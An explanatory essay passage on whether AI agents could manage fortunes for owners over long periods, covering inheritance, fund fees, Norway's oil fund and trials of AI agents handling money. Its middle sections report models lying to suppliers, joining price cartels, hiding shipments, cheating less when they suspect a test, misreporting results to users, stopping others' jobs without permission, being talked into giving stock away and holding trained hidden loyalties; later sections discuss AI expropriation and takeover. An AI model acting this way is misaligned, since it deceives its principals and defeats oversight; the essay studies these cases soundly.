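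An elasticity of 0.04 after nearly six centuries is surprisingly high. If each generation passed on 40% of its advantage, as is common in modern studies of parents and children, almost nothing would remain after 20 generations. If advantage passed only from parent to child, each generation would have to pass on about 85% to produce the 0.04 figure. Barone and Mocetti suggest that people hardly moved up or down before industrialisation, and that grandparents may matter as well as parents. The method can't trace actual family trees, so people who share a surname may be unrelated. Families that left Florence or died out are also missing, though Barone and Mocetti checked whether these problems changed the result.

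The same figure is discouraging for an owner worried about share. If one family's ancestors earned ten times as much as another's, its descendants would earn only about 10% more than the other family's today. If both families had kept their shares of the city's income, the ratio would still be ten to one. A family can also lose most of its share and still rank high. If its wealth falls from 1,000 times the average to 20 times, it loses 98% of its share but is still comfortably in the richest 1%.

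Much of what Florentine families passed down was probably access to schooling and professions, which a trustee cannot manage. Trammell and Patel expect inherited knowledge and connections to stop mattering once machines do all the work. Children's wealth would then depend only on their parents' wealth per child and the fraction the parents pass on.

### What hired managers cost

The economist William Sharpe pointed out in 1991 that investors who try to beat the market must, as a group, fall short of it by the amount of their costs. All investors together own the whole market. Those who hold a proportional share of everything earn the market return before costs, so the rest must also earn it on average before costs, and one manager can beat the market only if others fall short of it.

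The economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French found that mutual funds investing in American shares from 1984 to 2006 together trailed comparable investments by about 1% a year, roughly what they charged in fees. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which includes funds that closed, reports that about 90% of actively managed funds holding large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 in the 15 years to the end of 2024. That comparison is slightly unfair to the funds, because an index has no costs.

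Delegating investment has become much cheaper. According to the fund industry's trade association, investors in American equity mutual funds paid an average of 1.04% of their assets a year in 1996 and 0.40% in 2024. In 2024, actively managed funds charged about 0.64% and index funds 0.05%. At those rates, an owner with $50 million would pay $320,000 a year for actively managed funds and $25,000 for index funds.

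Very large investors may do better than the index. Piketty found that from 1980 to 2010, American university endowments earned higher returns the larger they were at the start. Harvard, Yale and Princeton averaged 10.2% a year after inflation and costs, compared with 6.2% for endowments of less than $100 million. Over 30 years, that gap would triple the larger fund's wealth relative to the smaller one's. Piketty attributes it to big endowments being able to afford better managers and having access to investments closed to others.

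Results from three universities over three unusually good decades are weak evidence for a general rule, and the advantage isn't reliable from year to year. In the year to June 2024, American endowments above $5 billion returned 9.1%, while those below $50 million returned 13.0%. The smaller endowments held more listed shares, which had an excellent year. But rich households seem to have some lasting advantages. *The distribution of capital gains in the United States* finds that they earn more on housing, own businesses that sell at higher multiples of their profits and pay lower property tax rates.

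### Norway's oil fund

Small owners could get the advantages of size by pooling their money, as Norway has done for the whole country. Its Government Pension Fund Global invests the state's oil and gas income in shares, bonds and property abroad. At the end of 2025 the fund held about 21 trillion kroner, or more than $350,000 per resident, and owned about 1.5% of the world's listed shares.

Voters elect a parliament, the finance ministry sets the investment mandate, and a division of the central bank does the investing. Despite this long chain of delegation, running the fund costs only about 0.04% of its value a year. Since 1998 the managers have earned about 4% a year after inflation and costs, and have beaten the ministry's benchmark by about a quarter of a percentage point. They publish every holding, and the ministry limits how far they can stray from the benchmark, so a careless or dishonest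 manager would find it hard to do much damage unnoticed.

Since 2017, a Norwegian government guideline has limited spending, over time, to about 3% of the fund a year, which is the return the government expects after inflation. A fund that earns 4% and pays out 3% grows by only 1% a year, while the world economy has grown by about 3%. Without further deposits from oil and gas, the fund would halve relative to the world economy roughly every 35 years. If Norway spent nothing, the fund would grow about 1% a year faster than the world economy. The manager therefore earns enough to keep up, but the owner's spending would make the fund fall behind.

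That may suit Norwegians well, since they chose the rule to support public services, not to own a larger share of the world's assets. Their experience also applies less widely than it seems to, because Norway was already rich, well governed and democratic when it set up the fund. The arrangement has existed for less than a lifetime, and no individual can withdraw a share or dismiss the managers.

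Norway also bars its fund from buying shares in unlisted companies, which make up a large part of the economy. The fund's managers have asked for permission, but in 2024 the government again refused because it was concerned about high fees and how little outsiders can find out about such companies.

### A few winning companies, many of them private

Missing a single sector could be costly, because a few companies produce most of the gains. The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder examined about 26,000 American shares listed between 1926 and 2016. The best 4% of companies accounted for the stock market's entire gain over Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. More than half of the shares did worse than Treasury bills over their lifetimes. In a later study of about 64,000 companies worldwide from 1990 to 2020, Bessembinder and colleagues found that 2.4% accounted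 for the whole net gain.

These figures don't prove that a skilled delegate could have spotted the winners. Suppose every share has an even chance each year of rising by 50% or falling by 40%. The average share gains 5% a year and is up 63% after ten years, but 62% of the shares are worth less than at the start. A few lucky shares produce the gains, though no company started out better than another. A delegate who picks 20 shares will probably miss most of the big winners, while an index fund owns all the listed ones.

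But an index fund buys successful companies only after they list, and new companies also dilute the owners of old ones. In 2003 Bernstein and Arnott estimated that American earnings per share had grown about two percentage points a year more slowly than the economy, because companies kept issuing new shares and new companies kept appearing. This is an observed form of the leak to newcomers that Millidge describes. Part of it isn't a loss, since people who buy new shares bring new money into the business. Owners who don't live on their dividends can also make up the difference by reinvesting them.

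Index funds also can't buy private firms, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets such as unpatented technology. Outsiders find these hard to value, and a company that explains them to the public may help its competitors. Small investors therefore offer less for the shares than a large investor who can send in experts, and the company has less reason to go public.

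The 19% figure covers all closely held companies outside finance, from young technology firms to family-owned car dealers, and a growing private sector isn't necessarily a more profitable one. Large American private equity funds, which buy whole companies, have earned about the same as the stock market after fees since the mid-2000s. Outside investors may therefore miss less than the figure suggests, because fund managers and founders keep much of any extra return.

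Trammell and Patel expect private ownership to spread further if wealth becomes very concentrated, since few companies would list just to reach investors with hardly any money. But they note that AI could make private firms easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool. Starting with little wealth would be less of a disadvantage for a satiable owner whose delegate could do either.

### How large the losses are

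The next table expresses these findings as yearly losses. Each loss is measured relative to an owner who avoids it but otherwise earns the same return. The row on private firms assumes they hold 19% of corporate capital and earn three percentage points more than listed firms. Nobody has measured that gap in returns well, and it could be zero.

| Loss | Yearly cost | Years until relative wealth halves |
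| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending 3% of the fortune, as Norway's guideline allows | 3.0% | 23 |
| Division between two heirs every 30 years | 2.3% for each heir | 30 |
| A 40% estate tax every 30 years | 1.7% | 41 |
| Fees of an average active fund | 0.64% | 108 |
| No access to private firms | 0.6% | 120 |
| A 5% tax on a 6% return | 0.3% | 230 |
| Fees of an average index fund | 0.05% | 1,400 |

The three largest losses to a fortune are spending, division among heirs and estate taxes, and an owner can avoid much of them. The owner can spend a fixed allowance instead of a percentage of the fortune, and can keep the fortune in an undivided trust, which prevents division among heirs and, in some places, repeated estate taxes. An owner who did this and held an index fund would still lose a little under 1% a year to fees, tax on gains and missed returns from private firms, compared with a rival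 who escaped all three. At that rate, the owner's wealth relative to the rival's would halve about every 75 years.

Most of that remainder comes from missing out on private firms, and this loss could grow. If private firms held 60% of corporate capital and kept the same three-point advantage, an owner without access to them would lose 1.8% a year, more than the loss from the estate tax in the table.

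## Tests and trials of AI agents entrusted with money

An index fund charges so little that an AI delegate would have to offer its owner something more, such as finding and running the private businesses that index funds can't buy. Human managers have published their results for decades, but AI agents have handled money for only a couple of years, mostly in simulations, small-stakes experiments and a few real shops.

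Counting the money at the end of a trial shows how skilled an agent is at growing wealth. Loyalty is harder to observe because it shows only when the agent has a chance to serve itself or someone else at the owner's expense. Most trials so far have measured skill and produced evidence about loyalty only by accident.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for a simulated year. The model looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices, restocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers overcharge or change the terms after agreeing to them, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Andon Labs tells the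 model in its instructions that it will be scored only on its final bank balance.

The table shows each model's average final balance and reported conduct, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
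| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels when it had rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

GPT-6 Astra multiplied its $500 by 31, but this score measures how well a model runs a small business and is weak evidence about returns on large sums. One machine on one street can serve only so many customers, so an owner with $50 million would need 100,000 such machines to invest it all this way. The models also have room to improve. The designers estimate that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, four times the best model's balance.

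The scores don't include the cost of running the models. A simulated year costs $810 in usage fees with GPT-6 Astra, or 5% of its profit, and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, or less than 1%. These fees shrink Astra's lead over Sol from about $1,090 to $380, so an owner might reasonably choose Sol even though it is slightly less skilled.

None of this tests whether the agent is loyal, because the agent has nothing to buy for itself and the simulation stops before the owner asks for the money. To test loyalty, a tester could have the owner withdraw half the balance in June, or order the agent to close a profitable business, and see whether it obeyed at once or found reasons to delay.

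### Lies to suppliers and pacts with rivals

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if its written reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 once lowered all the prices it had really paid by about a fifth and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower prices. In another run, after its supplier refused a discount, it told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices it had asked for, and the competitor matched them.

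GPT-6 Sol kept selling stock it had promised to withdraw. When Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments by mistake, it wrote in its notes a policy of hiding them.

Andon Labs also runs an "arena", in which several models manage vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Fable 5 planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

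Simpler software can also keep prices high. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to do so without anyone telling them to collude, and evidence of the same effect among German petrol stations after 2017.

The agents did all this to make money for the owner, so it wasn't disloyal in the usual sense. But the owner might be held responsible, since price-fixing is a crime in many countries. A satiable owner has more reason to worry about this than an insatiable one, because a little extra profit adds almost nothing to a satiable owner's utility, while a large fine or the loss of a business could threaten what they live on.

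Carlsmith listed a rival's willingness to lie, cheat and steal as one reason good agents might fail to keep up. Honesty doesn't seem to have been much of a handicap in this benchmark, since the most profitable model never lied and Opus 5.5 lied and made the least of the five. But comparing different models can't show how much lying helped any one of them, and at least one of Opus 5.5's lies won it a discount.

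### Agents that suspect a test

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth on Vending-Bench 2 in November 2026. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the model suspected throughout the simulated year that it was being tested, and it recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and mistook customers' complaints for exam questions. It also bargained weakly and missed wholesale prices because it placed only small orders. Its suspicion may have made it too cautious, in which case the score understates its skill.

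An agent that suspects it is being tested can also look more honest than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task, so the exact numbers may not hold up.

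In some of the other tasks, Fable 5.2 said its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the differences mattered. This is closer to what an owner should fear than a lie to a soft-drink wholesaler, because the model misled the person it was working for.

An owner could try to keep a delegate honest by telling it that every day is a test. That would work only while the delegate believed it, and a delegate managing a large fortune would have plenty of evidence that the money was real.

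### Agents that bargain for different owners

Agents that handle money for different owners will have to deal with each other. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market for studying this, in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The models of the time could find nearly the best deals if the search tools were ideal. But they strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a fast reply was 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. An owner whose agent buys this way will overpay, even if the agent is loyal.

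In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then haggled over real goods on their behalf for a week without consulting them again. Each employee had $100 to spend, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought its employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

The employees didn't know that Anthropic was running four copies of the market at once. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. On average, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost its owner roughly an eighth of the price per trade. In one case, the same buyer paid the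 same seller $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as other people rated theirs. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance.

A satiable owner is especially likely to keep a second-rate delegate without noticing, because the losses hardly affect how the owner lives. Suppose such a delegate loses an eighth of the price whenever it sells a private asset, and sells a tenth of the fortune each year. The owner then loses about 1.25% of the fortune a year, enough to halve their wealth every 55 years relative to a rival with a better delegate. Second-hand bikes may be a poor guide to buildings and private companies, but all three lack a public market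 price that an owner could check. Listed shares have one, so a weak bargainer would lose far less on them.

In theory, a satiable owner can gain a lot by having someone else bargain for them. A standard prediction, from the mathematician John Nash, is that two parties will choose the split that maximises the product of their gains in utility. Two owners with linear utility who can make $100 million together would take $50 million each. If one of them instead had the levelling-off utility function used earlier, that owner would take only about $22 million, however rich they already were. That amount provides nearly 90% of the utility they could get from the deal, so they would rather settle than risk losing it. A delegate with a linear goal would hold out for $50 million.

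Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Thomas Schelling's related point that people can gain by sending an agent whose incentives differ from their own. AI makes this easier, since developers can choose an agent's preferences more freely than an employer can choose an employee's. They warn that if everyone sends a tougher agent, the agents may fail to agree and destroy the gains from trade.

Instructions alone may not make an agent a tougher negotiator. Some employees in Project Deal told their agents to bargain hard, but Anthropic found no significant effect on prices after accounting for the higher asking prices these employees had set. The choice of model mattered much more than the instructions.

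### One delegate each or one for everybody

Agents can also do badly for their owners when they have to share a resource. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built 77 scenarios in which several users want different things from a shared resource. They compared one agent serving everyone with a team that has a separate agent for each user.

In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams achieved 30% if their agents could message each other and 7% if they couldn't. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%. Many agents in the larger teams never did anything. Among Sonnet 5 agents that could message each other, 66% took some action in teams of four but only 10% in teams of sixteen.

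GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. The group usually did better in runs with such interference. An owner whose agent leaves other people's jobs alone might lose out to one whose agent doesn't, but this is a guess, because Paliskara and colleagues mainly scored the group's results.

In another set of scenarios, personal assistants placed a joint food order or booked a trip. The single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, the agent that placed the order had often not yet seen the message about the request. When the researchers reran the failed Opus 5 runs and blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block.

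Much of the damage seems to come from missing rules, which people can supply. In scenarios about booking urgent patients into a full clinic, extra instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. But someone needs the authority to set the rules, and owners competing for the same assets may not accept a common authority.

For satiable owners, these results slightly favour pooling money under one manager, as Norway does, over giving everyone a separate AI delegate. But pooling has the opposite weakness to the one *Worse Together* found, because one disloyal or faulty manager could ruin everyone at once.

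### Testing loyalty directly

A few researchers have started to score agents' loyalty. *Loyal Agents* (2026) tests agents that deal with other parties on a user's behalf. One set of tests measures how well the agent serves the user's interests and how much private information it leaks that could weaken the user's position. Graded by another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 62 for serving the user and 38 for leaks, where a lower leak score is better.

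If an agent lets a seller learn that its owner would pay up to $100 million for a company, the owner will probably pay close to that. But an agent can keep its owner's secrets and still refuse to return the money, so a good score on a test for leaks covers only part of what a long-term owner needs. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that researchers can also train models to hold a hidden loyalty to a particular person or organisation, which outside testers may fail to find.

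### Shops with real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), run with help from Andon Labs, put a Claude model nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first phase. Claudius offered metal cubes for less than they cost, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also gave employees a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers were employees. Anthropic reported that when one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to the discounts, then brought them back within days.

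The second phase used newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what an item had cost, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. By late 2025, most weeks were profitable. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures and checklists.

Adding an AI manager helped less. Anthropic appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose discipline. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, which limits how well one copy can audit another.

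Project Vend was a test of skill, but the agent, Claudius, also proved disloyal to the owner. It took nothing for itself but gave the owner's money to customers who asked nicely. Agency theory usually ignores this kind of disloyalty, because economists mostly worry about agents who take too much for themselves. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it act like the customers' friend.

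Larger shops have struggled too. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a boutique in San Francisco with an AI manager, a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises a local reporter's visit in September, describes a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that a Gemini model lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model. New shops and cafés often lose money under human managers as well, and neither account compares the AI with a person running the same business.

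### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The newest real-money trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, gave models more freedom. Starting on November 30, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each invented and ran five businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a website. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

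| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All fifteen businesses started with $1,000 and lost money. Together they took in $826 and lost $2,742, or 18% of their starting capital, not counting the cost of running the models. Astra came first among the three agents because it spent little on advertising and turned customers away.

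Three days is very little time for a new business to find customers, so these losses don't rule out the models making a profit over a year. Fable 5.2 did find buyers, mostly for building-permit reports and same-day funeral programmes. It turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

During the trial, Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date. Faisal also reports that Astra filed 21 requests for human help and wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Many owners would like a delegate to be that careful about legal commitments, but such a delegate would be slow if the owner had stopped paying attention.

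### Trading contests

Most of a large fortune would be in investments, so trading contests seem closer to the job. In Alpha Arena, the American AI lab Nof1 gives several leading models equal sums of real money, lets them trade without human help, and publishes their gains and losses. According to *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 新浪网, Nof1 wants to see how models behave under real financial constraints.

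In the first season, in autumn 2025, six models each had $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about seventeen days. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22%, OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than 60%, and four of the six lost money. The models could borrow to enlarge their bets, so luck could easily have decided the ranking. Bitcoin often moves by 2% or 3% in a day, so an unskilled trader who holds five times their own money in it could expect to gain or lose roughly 50% over seventeen days.

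A contest that ranks agents by their gains also rewards recklessness. If six agents make huge bets, one of them will probably win, and the owners of the rest may be ruined. A satiable owner who hired last season's winner might be hiring the agent that took the biggest risks. Like the vending machine trial, the contest doesn't test loyalty, because the agents can't keep what they earn.

### Delegates that outsiders captured

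Outsiders can take control of an agent even when it isn't trying to betray anyone. During Project Vend, an employee named Mihir joined a vote on what to call the AI chief executive. After a colleague made unsupported claims about the votes, the agent Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the organisers had to step in.

Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that the venture went broke. According to Slashdot, the reporters talked the agent into giving away its whole stock, without breaking into any computer.

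The same weakness would do far more harm with more money at stake. Suppose a cryptocurrency exchange lets an AI tool approve transfers, and thieves trick the tool into mistaking their orders for the exchange's. They could then empty customers' accounts without bribing any employees.

Such a theft would differ from the usual betrayal by a steward or a general, because the agent wouldn't be taking the money for itself. An owner who has spent years making sure an agent is loyal still has to make sure it knows whose orders to follow. The owner might also be slow to notice a theft, since a captured agent could keep sending reassuring reports.

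Attackers will put more effort into stealing larger sums. Office workers tricked Claudius for fun, but its fridge of drinks was worth too little for a criminal group to spend months on. An agent that safely manages $1,000 for a year has faced almost none of the attacks that $1 billion would attract.

### From months to a century

Even a perfect record over a few months would be weak evidence of how an agent would perform over a century. One reason is that skill takes a long time to measure. If a manager truly beats the market by an average of one percentage point a year, and the difference varies from year to year with a standard deviation of five points, the uncertainty in the average after *n* years is 5/√*n* points. The one-point advantage would be twice that uncertainty only after 100 years. A three-point advantage would reach the same threshold after about 11 years, so a short trial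 can identify a terrible manager or a brilliant one, but not the small, steady differences that matter most over a century.

Testers can study rare betrayals faster by running many agents at once. If 300 agents each manage money for a year and none steals any, testers can be about 95% confident that the yearly risk of theft is below 1%. But even a 1% yearly risk is too high for an agent that has to serve for a century, and lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 agents. These calculations assume that the agents fail independently and that the temptation to steal stays the same. However, the agents may be copies of one another, and the fortune may be a thousand times larger by the end of the century.

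A longer test wouldn't solve this, because the delegate keeps changing. Opus 5 joined cartels in every arena game, while Opus 5.5 joined them in none. GPT-6 Astra never lied to a supplier, but GPT-6 Sol, from the same family, did. An owner who replaced the model once a year would employ a hundred delegates in a century, each starting without a record of its own.

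## Whether owners' claims would be honoured, and the rules proposed to protect them

An owner could lose everything even if their agent served perfectly for a century, because a fortune is a set of claims that courts, registries and police have to enforce. Russian landowners lost their estates in 1917 however well their stewards had managed them. Owners who do no work and live among far more capable machines would depend entirely on their claims being enforced.

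### Retirees in a machine economy

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, argued that such owners could be safe. He compared them to people choosing a foreign country to retire in. Retirees have no work to offer, so they need neighbours who respect their property, but the neighbours' other values hardly matter. If future robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected humans, Hanson expected human "retirement income" to buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

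Hanson later applied the idea to an economy run by "ems", emulations of human brains on fast computers. Ems would earn subsistence wages. Biological humans would do almost no work but could own most of the em economy for a while. Hanson thought ems might be reluctant to rob or kill humans if both groups relied on the same legal, financial and political systems and kept up social ties.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that ems live too fast for this to last. They would experience millennia in one human year, so even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%. That implies about 100 em generations a year, since 1 − 0.995^100 is 39%. If a generation lasted 30 human years and had the same risk, the chance would be 1.7% per century, so most of Caplan's result comes from the ems' speed. The calculation assumes that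 every generation brings a new risk. If the danger depends mainly on whether the first ems accept human law, later generations add much less risk.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that "a reasonable hope" is different from "don't worry". He could say little about what would happen after the em era, which he expected to last a year or two. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that his argument made humans likely to be wiped out within the first year. A 40% chance in the first year is less than even, though it would rise to 64% after two years. The two economists were closer than this exchange suggests. After a public debate, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%, but a satiable owner would pay almost anything to escape a risk of that size.

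Caplan's fear also depends on what kind of minds the machines have. In a summary for Econlib, he predicted that humans would stay in charge of politics and business if AIs had robot-like minds. He expected trouble if their minds were like ours, because they would soon develop a separate identity and notice that a small class of "true rentiers" held most of the wealth and contributed nothing.

### Doubts about property law and the state

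Trammell and Patel's forecast that patient savers will end up owning nearly everything assumes that property law will keep working. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts their arithmetic but thinks it is unwise to expect today's property rights to last into an age of superintelligence. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared such property claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

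Mowshowitz expects problems whether or not AIs can own property. If they can't, they will find it hard to trade, and the property system may stop working for much of the economy. If they can, he expects them to end up with nearly all the capital, because AIs that someone has told to seek the best returns will get them. The AIs might then take what humans have left while still respecting each other's property, as has often happened to rich groups that lost political power.

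In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd that AI would become so capable yet remain under human control and the property law of 2025. He thinks an AI that humans can't control is more realistic. If abundance arrives instead, he expects people's understanding of property to change considerably. That change would threaten insatiable owners more than satiable ones, because a society could take away owners' galaxies and still leave everyone a house.

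In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman expects democracies to redistribute more than they do now. He imagines a person who could earn $500,000 a year in wages or receive $100 million a year from shared land and resource revenue, and thinks voters would easily choose the second. Governments could raise the money by auctioning natural resources, which would barely discourage production once industry had grown as far as resources allowed. Even at today's rates of redistribution, a hundredfold rise in output would make people about a hundred times richer. A satiable citizen of such a democracy might not need to accumulate a fortune or hire an agent to do it.

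Dictatorships worry Shulman much more. Rulers have had to restrain themselves partly because they needed soldiers, police and taxpayers, and robots could replace all three. If automated police obeyed only the president, and not also a parliament, that arrangement might be nearly impossible to change. Shulman wants countries to settle such matters in advance. They could require broad political support for the motives that developers train into leading AI systems, give supreme courts immediate power to hear disputes, and sign treaties about the oceans and space. He also thinks the freedom to emigrate would protect people. Owners could use that freedom more easily if their wealth were portable.

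The AI researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that democracy would last. Humans control states partly because they staff the offices and the army, and can revolt. Kulveit expects these sources of control to weaken as human labour loses value. Trammell and Patel had suggested that people might keep some power through their ability to cause havoc, for example with engineered viruses. Kulveit answered that such weapons endanger humans much more than they endanger a state run by machines, and would give that state a reason to want fewer humans around. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also predicts that states will lose their incentive to care about people, but is less concerned with poverty than with a society in which today's imbalances of power become permanent.

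### Owners who can't check what they own

Even under a working government, an owner can lose property if they can't find out what they have. Suppose someone checks their shares only on a phone, and a thief infects it with software that fakes every page. The software shows that their shares in a chipmaker have become worthless, displays fake news reports and videos explaining why, and answers in a fake voice when they call the police.

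Most losses would probably be less dramatic. Majority shareholders might sell a company too cheaply to another firm they own, or pay themselves salaries instead of paying dividends to all shareholders. The law forbids much of this, but somebody has to notice the abuse and prove it. A contented owner who rarely looks at the accounts is badly placed to do either, and may have nobody to ask except the delegate.

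Pooling helps owners protect their claims, because thousands of people who hold units in the same fund can compare their statements, and a large fund can afford lawyers and independent auditors. People also owned things before photographs and recordings existed, by relying on institutions whose reputation depended on accurate records.

### The case for secure property among machines

Machines that own property need secure title themselves. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that the other 49 American states could seize Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion, by amending the constitution or by war, which they would easily win. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because every other owner would then fear being next, and people would stop working and investing. Soviet Russia tried to do without private property between 1918 and 1921, and Lenin retreated as the economy collapsed. On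 this account, AIs with property of their own would leave human rentiers alone, even useless and unpopular ones.

This protection is stronger when humans own less. Suppose humans hold a fraction *h* of all wealth and AIs hold the rest. If the AIs seize the human share, the resulting fear destroys a fraction *d* of all wealth. The AIs had 1 − *h* before and have 1 − *d* afterwards, so they gain only if *h* is greater than *d*. If humans own 80%, the AIs gain even if seizure destroys three-quarters of all wealth, but if humans own 1%, the AIs lose if it destroys more than 1%. Humans would therefore be most at risk early on, when they still own most of the wealth but are no longer useful. A satiable owner who orders growth for security can pay for more protection, but also becomes a more valuable target.

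The argument fails if AIs can rob humans without frightening one another, which would make *d* close to zero. For example, when Edward I expelled England's Jews in 1290 and took their houses and the debts owed to them, England's other landowners kept investing. Assadi accepts that AIs might settle on a rule that protects only AIs, but thinks this is less likely if many kinds of AI join mixed organisations gradually. He also accepts that a single dominant AI would have no reason to respect property. Runaway improvement in AI software could produce such an AI, and he puts the chance of that improvement at 5–10%. His worst historical case is Tasmania, where European colonists suddenly met a much less technologically advanced people with whom they shared no law, and destroyed them.

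Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to reach a similar proposal. They argue that under present law, humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disabling the other first, whatever the other does. Giving AIs a right not to be harmed would change little. Giving them rights to make contracts, hold property and sue would allow many small trades, whose benefits both sides would lose by fighting. Assadi points out that this relies on AIs wanting to buy human labour. A rentier in a fully automated economy has no labour to sell, but could still rent out land or machines.

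Patel's *Give AIs a stake in the future* compares humans to American pensioners. A worker with a six-figure salary gives roughly 20% of it to old people, mostly because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. At a 99% tax rate the same worker might leave, so humans shouldn't ask AIs for too much. The comparison is imperfect because pensioners vote and workers expect to grow old, while AIs won't become human. But newer models may make an AI obsolete, and an obsolete AI living on its savings would need the same protection as a human rentier. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) also discusses AI retirement.

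### Bostrom's taxes and the need for a world authority

Several writers propose changing the rules of the competition rather than relying on owners to survive it. Some of these rules would protect an owner's share of all wealth, while others would guarantee only enough to live on.

| Rule | What it mainly protects |
| --- | --- |
| Subsidies for people who live for more than growth | Level; also share if the subsidy grows with the economy |
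| Progressive capital tax | Share |
| Minimum spending rate | Share |
| Maximum spending rate | Level |
| Access to private firms for small investors | Share |
| Basic income | Level |
| AI that binds heirs and managers | Share |
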